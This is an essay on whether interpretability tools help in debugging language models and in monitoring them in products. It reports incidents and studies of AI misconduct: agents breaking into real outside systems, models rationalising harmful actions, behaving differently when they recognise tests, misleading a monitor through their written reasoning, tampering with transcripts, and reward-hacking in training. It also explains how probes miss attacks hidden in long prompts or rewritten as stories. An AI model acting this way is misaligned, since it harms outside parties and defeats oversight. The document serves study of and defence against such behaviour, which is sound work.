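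How much this matters depends on the purpose. Two rival explanations could both meet Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding if both led to good predictions. For a chess player learning an idea from AlphaZero, it doesn't matter if the idea has a second description. Someone who wants to know how the network actually works would need to find predictions on which the rival explanations differ, and test them. That is ordinary scientific practice, but it takes more work than has gone into most papers on large models.

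### How much research curiosity can justify

Curiosity is a respectable reason for research, and governments pay for telescopes because of it. But it does not determine how much to spend, and much of the research it calls for here is cheap. InceptionV1 is small, the Qwen models are free to download, and a university group can learn a great deal about neurons without access to a company's most advanced system. Curiosity alone gives such a company little reason to open its models' internals to outsiders, and gives a funder no particular reason to choose neural networks over other subjects.

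Donald Stokes's *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) offers a way to strengthen the argument. Policymakers tended to place research on a line from pure to applied, and Stokes thought that this left out some of the best science. Louis Pasteur studied fermentation partly because alcohol producers were losing their batches, and the work helped found microbiology. Stokes called this *use-inspired basic research*, in which a practical problem determines what fundamental understanding researchers seek.

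Interpretability fits the description well when someone already has a use for the results. In the Alzheimer's study, the general question was how a network represents a fragment of DNA, and the practical one was which signals were worth testing in the laboratory. Answering the first helped answer the second, and the test on an independent cohort of 25 people could have shown that the answer was useless. A study that only names neurons has no such check. Its descriptions may be correct, but the researchers find out only when someone uses them for a task and it goes better or worse.

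Researchers looking for new knowledge about the world would do better to start with models of DNA, proteins and cells than with language models, though language models are the most remarkable networks and might be the first choice of someone led by curiosity. Scientists have good reason to think that the biological training data contain things they have missed, and they can't find these things by asking the models, which don't produce language.

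## Debugging: finding and repairing the cause of a fault

When a language model goes wrong, somebody has to find the cause, fix it without damaging anything else, and confirm that the fault is gone. Programmers call this debugging, and they have good tools for it in ordinary software. A stack trace, for example, lists the function calls that were in progress when a program crashed.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that engineers need something similar for neural networks. Its main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", and Goodfire thinks that tools for reading the model's internals might have helped them trace that impression to a cause. Goodfire sells such tools, and the essay describes no trial of them on this fault. OpenAI ended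 the problem by withdrawing the update, which required no diagnosis. But withdrawing an update also discards any improvements it made, and cannot fix a fault that was in the model from the start.

A tool can be good at locating faults and useless for repairing them, so the three tasks need separate evidence.

### Two diagnoses from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. During the audit before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to transcripts of these answers. In one transcript, the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all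 five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language that the model later used and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language.

The model seemed to have learned to guess each user's native language from very little evidence. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples in the training data.

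An engineer would want this from a debugging tool, but it is less clear that the engineer needed it here. The symptom was a foreign-language reply to an English prompt, and a simple language-detection program could search the training data for that combination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't compare the two methods. However, the search is easier to think of in hindsight, and the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look at the data.

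The second fault looked more like dishonesty. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. Words about deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

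Knowing this could affect the repair, since a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that hides results. An engineer could also have tested the explanation without examining the model's internals, by giving it a sum too hard to do without the tool. If the model then reported the tool's wrong answer, that would support the explanation.

In both cases the researchers drew hypotheses from the descriptions and confirmed them by other means. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because they found such claims are more often true.

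### An audit with a known answer

Case studies like these can't show how often a tool fails. To measure that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which Anthropic had planted a fault. Its training documents included an invented Oxford paper on the biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. The paper listed 52 supposed preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover the single motive behind these habits.

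Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder made success at least four times as likely, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented paper, they often found it almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. The autoencoder again helped these auditors.

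The benefit was largest without access to the training data, which developers normally have but their customers often lack. A company that builds a product on an open model can download the weights but usually not the training data, and it may have to explain strange behavior that someone else introduced.

Results in practice will probably be weaker, for two reasons. First, the fault was planted, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults may be unusually easy to read from activations. Second, the researchers trained their autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the hidden motive. An auditor facing an unknown fault would have to guess the layer or train several autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one for the open model Gemma-3-27B in a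 day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours.

### Persona features

Some faults have no obvious connection to the data that caused them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model a narrow bad habit such as writing insecure code. The model may then give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This is hard to debug from the outputs because nothing in a harmful answer about medicine points to programming examples as the cause.

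*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the link. The researchers compared activations before and after the fine-tuning, then steered the model with the features that had changed. The feature that was most effective at making the original model misbehave was activated most strongly, among the training documents, by quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on attempts to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a different character to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a kind of character rather than a single trait. On this account, the fine-tuning had strengthened a character that the model had already learned from its training documents.

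In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and it also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found stories about villains and domination.

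These studies explain the spread of the fault better than any list of bad answers could, but an engineer may not need the explanation. An engineer whose model misbehaves after fine-tuning will suspect the new examples first, and can replace them without knowing about personas. Changing the web documents is less practical, because finding text that matches a feature does not show that removing it would prevent the fault, and stories with villains are a large part of literature.

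### What internals added after the 2026 incidents

An ordinary fault gets a few hours of attention. In 2026 several AI companies had to explain much more serious faults, and their investigations show which kinds of evidence they relied on.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. The investigators wanted to know whether its internals matched what it wrote.

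They found some signs of a mismatch between the model's statements and its activations. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the natural language autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compared activations with those that typically precede a given word, detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched text. When the model answered follow-up questions by saying its actions were harmless, 4% of the 2,430 answers gave a stable signal of rationalisation.

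Anthropic called this evidence only weakly suggestive on its own. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" might reveal a hidden motive, or it might just summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic's investigators most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting.

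The clearest findings about causes came from editing the transcripts and rerunning the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In reruns of key moments, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a real, long-established business only lowered the rate to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. The behaviour therefore depended on whether the model treated the attack as authorised.

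The same method showed how quickly an instruction's effect on Mythos 5 weakened. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% three turns later.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of the actions of Mythos 5 because that model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Correcting this required no access to Mythos 5's internals. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions, the rate rose to about 50%.

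In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation appears to have used no interpretability methods. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never occur in the 91-page outside report on the incident, and he found the same in OpenAI's own report. Henry builds probes and wants investigators to use them.

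The reports' descriptions of their evidence fit his claim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI's technical report bases its account of the models' behaviour on their written reasoning, actions and outputs in the evaluation and in earlier training.

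OpenAI found from that material that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no model had ever solved. Only 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%, were unsolved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it. An engineer could act on these findings by removing broken tasks and no longer rewarding the shortcuts.

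Internals could still have helped. Henry quotes METR as saying that its investigators could not query the main model, and that OpenAI had told them its own researchers couldn't either. Unless a company has stored the activations, reading them means running the model again on the transcript. METR also found that agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. A record of the internals that the agents could not edit would still have been useful as a check.

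Even if the model had been available, the cost of running the tool would have been an obstacle, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put its practical limit at about ten thousand tokens. METR's transcripts were so long that its investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Someone would first have had to choose a few passages for the tool to analyze, most obviously by reading the text.

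### Why a feature that detects a concept may not control it

A feature may be active whenever a fault occurs without causing the fault. If later layers don't use the feature to produce the faulty output, suppressing it won't repair the fault.

A model with two numbers in its activation is enough to see why. Let both numbers be 1 when the text is about the colour green and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads only the first number and detects green perfectly. Suppose the later layers choose the next word using only the second number, so that the relevant output is g·h with g = (0, 1). Steering along the probe's direction changes *h* to h + αw, and the output changes by

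α g·w = α(0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = 0.

The probe is always right, and steering with it has no effect at any strength.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from its interpretability team, describes a real example. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, two features for green were active. They had similar example texts and made similar output words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into others that deal with colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

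They then tested how well anyone could tell such features apart in advance. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. The score was

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one. With the usual information, example texts and favoured output words, the model scored 0.446, only a little better than chance. Information about which later features each candidate feeds improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, but the first result should worry anyone who chooses features by their labels.

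An engineer with five possible causes can suppress each one and see what happens. Prediction matters more when there are thousands, or when the behaviour is too rare to test easily.

The same arithmetic explains side effects. Later layers use an activation for many purposes at once. If *r* is the list of weights used to compute some unrelated quantity, steering along *v* changes that quantity by α r·v. Pushing harder on the fault therefore also pushes harder on everything else that overlaps with *v*. With α = 10 and an overlap of 0.05, the unrelated quantity changes by 0.5. It stays the same only if *r* and *v* are exactly perpendicular, and no one can check that for every purpose in a large model. Even in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' simple rhyming experiment, steering had side effects, and the model sometimes produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

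### Steering against prompting and retraining

An engineer who wants different behaviour can also ask for it in the prompt or retrain the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares these options with steering. It tested how well each method could make two versions of Google's Gemma 2 include a chosen concept in their answers. A good answer had to contain the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently, so a method could not do well by repeating one word. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Simple methods that read activations did best when the task was only to detect a concept, which shows the same gap between detection and control across many concepts.

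AxBench is a fairly good test of customising a model but a weaker test of repairing one. A prompt can easily add a concept to an answer, but faults often persist when the prompt forbids them. Vetter and colleagues' results are more relevant here. They removed an unwanted behaviour by steering with one feature and brought the models almost back to normal, so steering is more promising for some repairs than AxBench suggests. Steering still has to outperform the alternatives on the same fault. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored a misaligned model, and this requires no knowledge of the model's features.

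Retraining can work even when nobody has found the cause. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a definitive source of its biased reasoning and did not find one. It knew, however, that it had left out some training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The investigators took a version from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same midway version, scored about 4.1.

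Prompting was the quickest repair in OpenAI's case. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product. The underlying model had not changed, so the fault might return in a setting without those instructions and software.

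For most faults, an engineer should begin with the simpler methods. If the behaviour appears reliably, editing the prompt will often reveal what triggers it, as it did for the random-number function in Karvonen and colleagues' study. A developer with a specific suspicion can search the training data, and one who knows what good behaviour looks like can train for it. Reading the model's internals becomes worthwhile when these methods fail, for instance when nobody has a plausible hypothesis, or when two explanations predict the same outputs but call for different repairs.

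### Confirming a repair

The usual way to confirm a repair is to repeat the test that exposed the fault and run others that check for new damage. Anthropic simulated the conditions of its incidents and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

This looks like a partial repair, but the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulated one. More generally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a company needs its repair to work for customers too.

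A model's internals may be most useful here. Anthropic applied the natural language autoencoder to Opus 4.6 during standard evaluations and counted how often the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. The descriptions indicated this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model rarely mentioned it in its text. In 7 of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the descriptions indicated recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, but the model never mentioned it in its text.

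These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, so they are better for comparing tests than for measuring how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers concede that asking the model whether it was in an evaluation might work, but they prefer the autoencoder because a question could prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed at the time, or to answer dishonestly.

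Steering can also change the conditions under which a repair is tested. Henry recounts an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers steered it away from representing the situation as fictional, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of them. Steering in random directions had no such effect. The higher rate was still no worse than its predecessor's, which was about 11%, so the model had improved, but by less than the score of zero implied. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this work in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, as one of the cases that moved his team toward tasks on which it can test whether interpretability helps.

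The black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. Signs in the descriptions that the model recognized a test fell or stayed level in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model rarely wrote that it suspected a test, so the researchers could have learned little from its text alone about whether the rewriting had worked.

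## Product reliability: reading internals while a product runs

No test before release covers everything that customers will type, so companies also monitor their models in use. They look for leaked personal data, invented facts and requests for help with a crime, and they may have to check every message while the customer waits. The usual black-box method is to have a second language model judge each message. Companies use probes instead mainly because they are much cheaper.

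### What a probe costs

Take a model with 70 billion weights whose activations are lists of 8,192 numbers. For each token, a probe computes w·h + b, which takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations. A second model of the same size uses each of its weights about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs

2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations

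for every token it reads. That is about 8.5 million times as much arithmetic as the probe.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to monitor every conversation could double the cost of a product. The probes they built at Google DeepMind cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. This gap is smaller than the one above, presumably in part because their probes compute more than one dot product per token.

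A probe needs this little computation only because the product's own model has already computed *h*. A company that rents a closed model receives only text, not activations. It can still pass the text through a smaller open model, called a sidecar, and probe that instead, but the sidecar adds computation. A sidecar with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a ninth of what the 70-billion-weight judge needs, and almost all of them go into producing the activations.

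Reading internals also takes engineering work. Someone has to collect labelled examples, and the software that runs the model has to pass the activations on without slowing the model down. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system built for this on vLLM, a common program for running language models.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a sidecar system that Goodfire built in 2025 with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Customers' messages to Rakuten's AI agents can contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to remove these before processing the messages further.

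Llama 3.1 8B reads each message in English or Japanese, and a sparse autoencoder turns its activations into features. A classifier then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. Real messages were too sensitive to use for training, so the researchers trained the classifier on artificial ones and tested it on real ones.

The probe achieved an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines two measures:

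F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision *P* is the share of flagged items that really are personal data and the recall *R* is the share of personal data that gets flagged. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably as judges.

Rakuten cared most about recall, because a missed address is worse than a false alarm. An F1 score of 96% doesn't determine recall on its own. If every flag was correct (a precision of 1), recall was 0.96 / (2 − 0.96), or about 92%, and about 8% of the personal data would go undetected.

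When the researchers prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data, it scored 51%. Goodfire presents the difference as evidence that a model's internals hold information that prompting doesn't bring out. But only the probe had been trained on examples of the task.

A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. It matched the probe when scoring required the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking at least half of the item was enough. The probe therefore fails the baseline test on accuracy, and probably on cost too if personal data is the only thing to detect.

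Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes better, but argues for probes because a company can keep adding them. Once the sidecar is running, adding a probe for medical details or confidential prices costs almost nothing and leaves the existing probes unchanged. To add a check to a fine-tuned model, the company would have to train it further or run a second model beside it. If each check needs its own small model, and a sidecar costs 20 times as much to run as one small model, probes become cheaper after the twentieth check. A company that can read its main model's activations needs no sidecar, so even its first probe is likely to be cheaper.

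### Invented names and facts

Language models sometimes invent court cases, dates and references. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag these inventions as the model writes them.

Five open models wrote long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported. A probe read activations near the end of the network and scored each token, and the highest score within a name became the score for the whole name.

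The researchers compared the probe with two methods that measure the model's uncertainty without reading its activations. *Semantic entropy* samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If a model gives 1912 as the date every time, its semantic entropy is zero, while a model that is guessing will tend to give different dates, which raises it. Generating the extra answers multiplies the compute needed. *Token entropy* takes less compute and measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens.

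The results below are AUROC scores, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Plain probe | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Short trivia answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Short trivia answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The probe was clearly better on long answers, where products most need help. On short answers from the smaller model, token entropy did slightly better, and it needs no labelled examples.

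A more elaborate probe, which also makes small trainable changes to the model's weights, scored 0.90 on the long factual answers. When the threshold was set to flag 10% of the genuine names, it caught 72% of the invented ones, compared with 65% for the plain probe and 39% for semantic entropy. But changing the weights can change the answers customers see, so the researchers tested a training penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour.

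A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The most accurate black-box method is probably the strong model with web search that supplied the labels. Obeso and colleagues trained the probe to imitate that model's judgments, so the probe can pass the baseline test only by being faster and cheaper. It does save time and money, because one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches.

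The probes seem mostly to recognise text that is likely to be false, and probably don't detect anything private to the model that wrote it. Probes trained on one model were nearly as good at judging text written by another, with AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This weakens the claim that the writing model's activations hold information that the text lacks, but it means a company that uses a closed model can check the answers with a probe on an open one.

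Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt Llama 3.3 70B and make it decline to answer whenever a score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in a hard factual test and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. The probe made the remaining answers more reliable, but any meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that their probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

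### Why most alarms can be false

How much an alarm is worth depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a product gives a million answers and one in every 1,000 is faulty. A monitor catches 95% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It then flags 950 of the 1,000 faulty answers and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087,

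or about 9%. Catching every fault would barely help, since the share would rise only to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

The effect of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the product blocks every flagged answer, it withholds more than ten good answers for each faulty one it stops. That may be acceptable for a filter that hides phone numbers, because hiding an order number by mistake does little harm. Customers of a coding assistant would tolerate far fewer wrongly blocked answers. If people review the alarms instead, at three minutes per alarm, a million answers require 547 hours of work.

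A cheaper option is to send only the flagged answers to a strong language model. Suppose that model also catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. About 90% of the answers flagged by both would be faulty, and the language model would read only 1.1% of the traffic. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the language model is more likely than average to misclassify an answer that the probe misclassified.

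A weak detector can still be useful for a common fault. If one name in five were invented, and a probe caught 72% of the invented names but also flagged 10% of the genuine ones, 64% of its alarms would be correct. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a probe with the same rates would be correct in less than 1% of its alarms.

### What happened when Google's inputs changed

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect when users of Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help with a cyberattack. Such requests are rare and look a lot like ordinary security work. When setting the alarm threshold, the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

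The probe used in most of the experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of its alarms would be real. Another probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. That probe missed 9.7% of the attacks but flagged only 0.1% of the ordinary prompts. At the same attack rate, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

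The researchers also combined a probe with a language-model judge. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, the system's cost is roughly proportional to the share of prompts sent to Flash. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The difference in errors could be due to chance, but the saving is not in doubt. This is the clearest case of a production probe passing the baseline test on cost.

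The probes did much worse when the inputs changed. A plain probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of harmless code. The reason is that it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is

(500 − 900,000) / 900,100 ≈ −0.999,

almost exactly what the code would score by itself.

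Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but then any one of a long prompt's hundreds of thousands of scores can cause a false alarm. One probe that used maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe, which averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

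Other changes remained difficult for the selected probe, which missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Flash, reading the text, missed 14% and 21%. Google has since put probes of this kind into user-facing Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

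A company that relies on a probe has to keep testing it as customers find new uses for the product. A new version of the model computes different activations, so the probe will usually need retraining. The measured error rates are no longer reliable if developers use the probe's score as a reward to train the model.

### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

Building these probes doesn't require knowing what any feature in Gemini means. Many researchers still expected probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features to be more reliable. A classifier that depends on a few recognisable concepts should be less likely to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data, so it should work better on new inputs.

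In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used known tricks to get around its safeguards. They then tested the probes on requests that used different tricks, and on prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capitals.

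Plain probes on the activations were nearly perfect even on the new kinds of request. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probes on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One experiment suggests that this happened because the autoencoder lost information that mattered for the task. When the researchers trained a plain probe on ĥ, the autoencoder's copy of the activation, instead of on *h*, the probe also did significantly worse on new requests.

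Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 classification tasks. They asked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes would help an engineer who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Under normal conditions, the engineer would choose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse than without these probes. They gave no consistent benefit when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than plain probes when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

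The fault may lie with current autoencoders rather than with the idea. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a commentary on the 113-task study, allows that a future version of the method might be more useful.

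Rakuten's system is an exception, because its sparse-autoencoder probes generalised better than plain ones from artificial to real messages. This surprised Goodfire, which suggests possible causes including an unusually large difference between training and real data, a smaller autoencoder than usual, and the Japanese text. The plain probes did better on English alone. A company choosing between them should try both on its own data, and the published evidence favours starting with the plain one.

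### Access without understanding

These results show that a product may need access to a model's activations but very little understanding of them, although the case for interpretability usually combines the two. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that a probe used only as a classifier should count not as interpretability but as a baseline that interpretability has to beat.

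By that standard, the success of Gemini's probes supports spending on labelled examples, better classifiers and software that makes activations available. It isn't evidence for the value of understanding the model's internals, because a company could buy all of that without paying anyone to find out what a feature represents.

Understanding might still help when a probe has learned the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before their comparison, and the correction may have helped the plain probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could also expose faults in a dataset.

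Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people use the meaning of the features, for example by removing those that a probe should ignore. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, asking a language model to rank features by relevance to the task and building probes from the most relevant ones. On inputs that differed from the training data, AUROC rose by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, while a third task seemed to need all the features. The gains are small, but this kind of selection is impossible with a plain probe, which has no labelled parts to remove.

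### Banks and rules on model risk

Banks are more likely than most companies to pay to understand a model as well as to access it, because they have to justify their models to supervisors. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) is by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, who write that the views are their own. They argue that tools such as SHAP can rank the inputs to a credit model but don't show how a language model computes its answer, and that banks could use the model's internals to find bias, reduce invented facts and document compliance.

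Tatsat and Shater demonstrate the methods on small open models and acknowledge that banks have not widely adopted them. The financial publication Risk.net carried a version of their work in September 2026 as *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) then reported on a research setup at the bank that reads the internals of AI agents and flags when they are about to do something risky. The setup is still some way from supervising real transactions.

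A warning before an agent acts would be worth more to a bank than an explanation afterwards, because the bank may be unable to reverse a payment. The black-box alternative, reading the agent's plan, works less well if the agent doesn't write the plan down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, and probes may pass the baseline test on accuracy as well as cost.

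A monitor that people can inspect may be less accurate. Another paper with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), studies how AI agents use tools such as databases and payment systems. In a preliminary comparison, plain probes were 96.3% accurate at judging how risky a tool call was, while probes built on a sparse autoencoder were 88.5% accurate and made three times as many errors. The gap was smaller in the paper's other set of results, 94.0% against 90.3%. The researchers kept the less accurate probes because they show which features contributed to an alarm. *GateWatch* goes further by converting a classifier into a Boolean circuit, a rule made of "and", "or" and "not" that a person can read.

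Whether a bank should accept more errors in return for a readable alarm depends partly on what its supervisors ask for. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors asked banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They did not prescribe a way of reading a neural network. A bank can monitor a language model and check its results by sampling its answers, without access to its activations.

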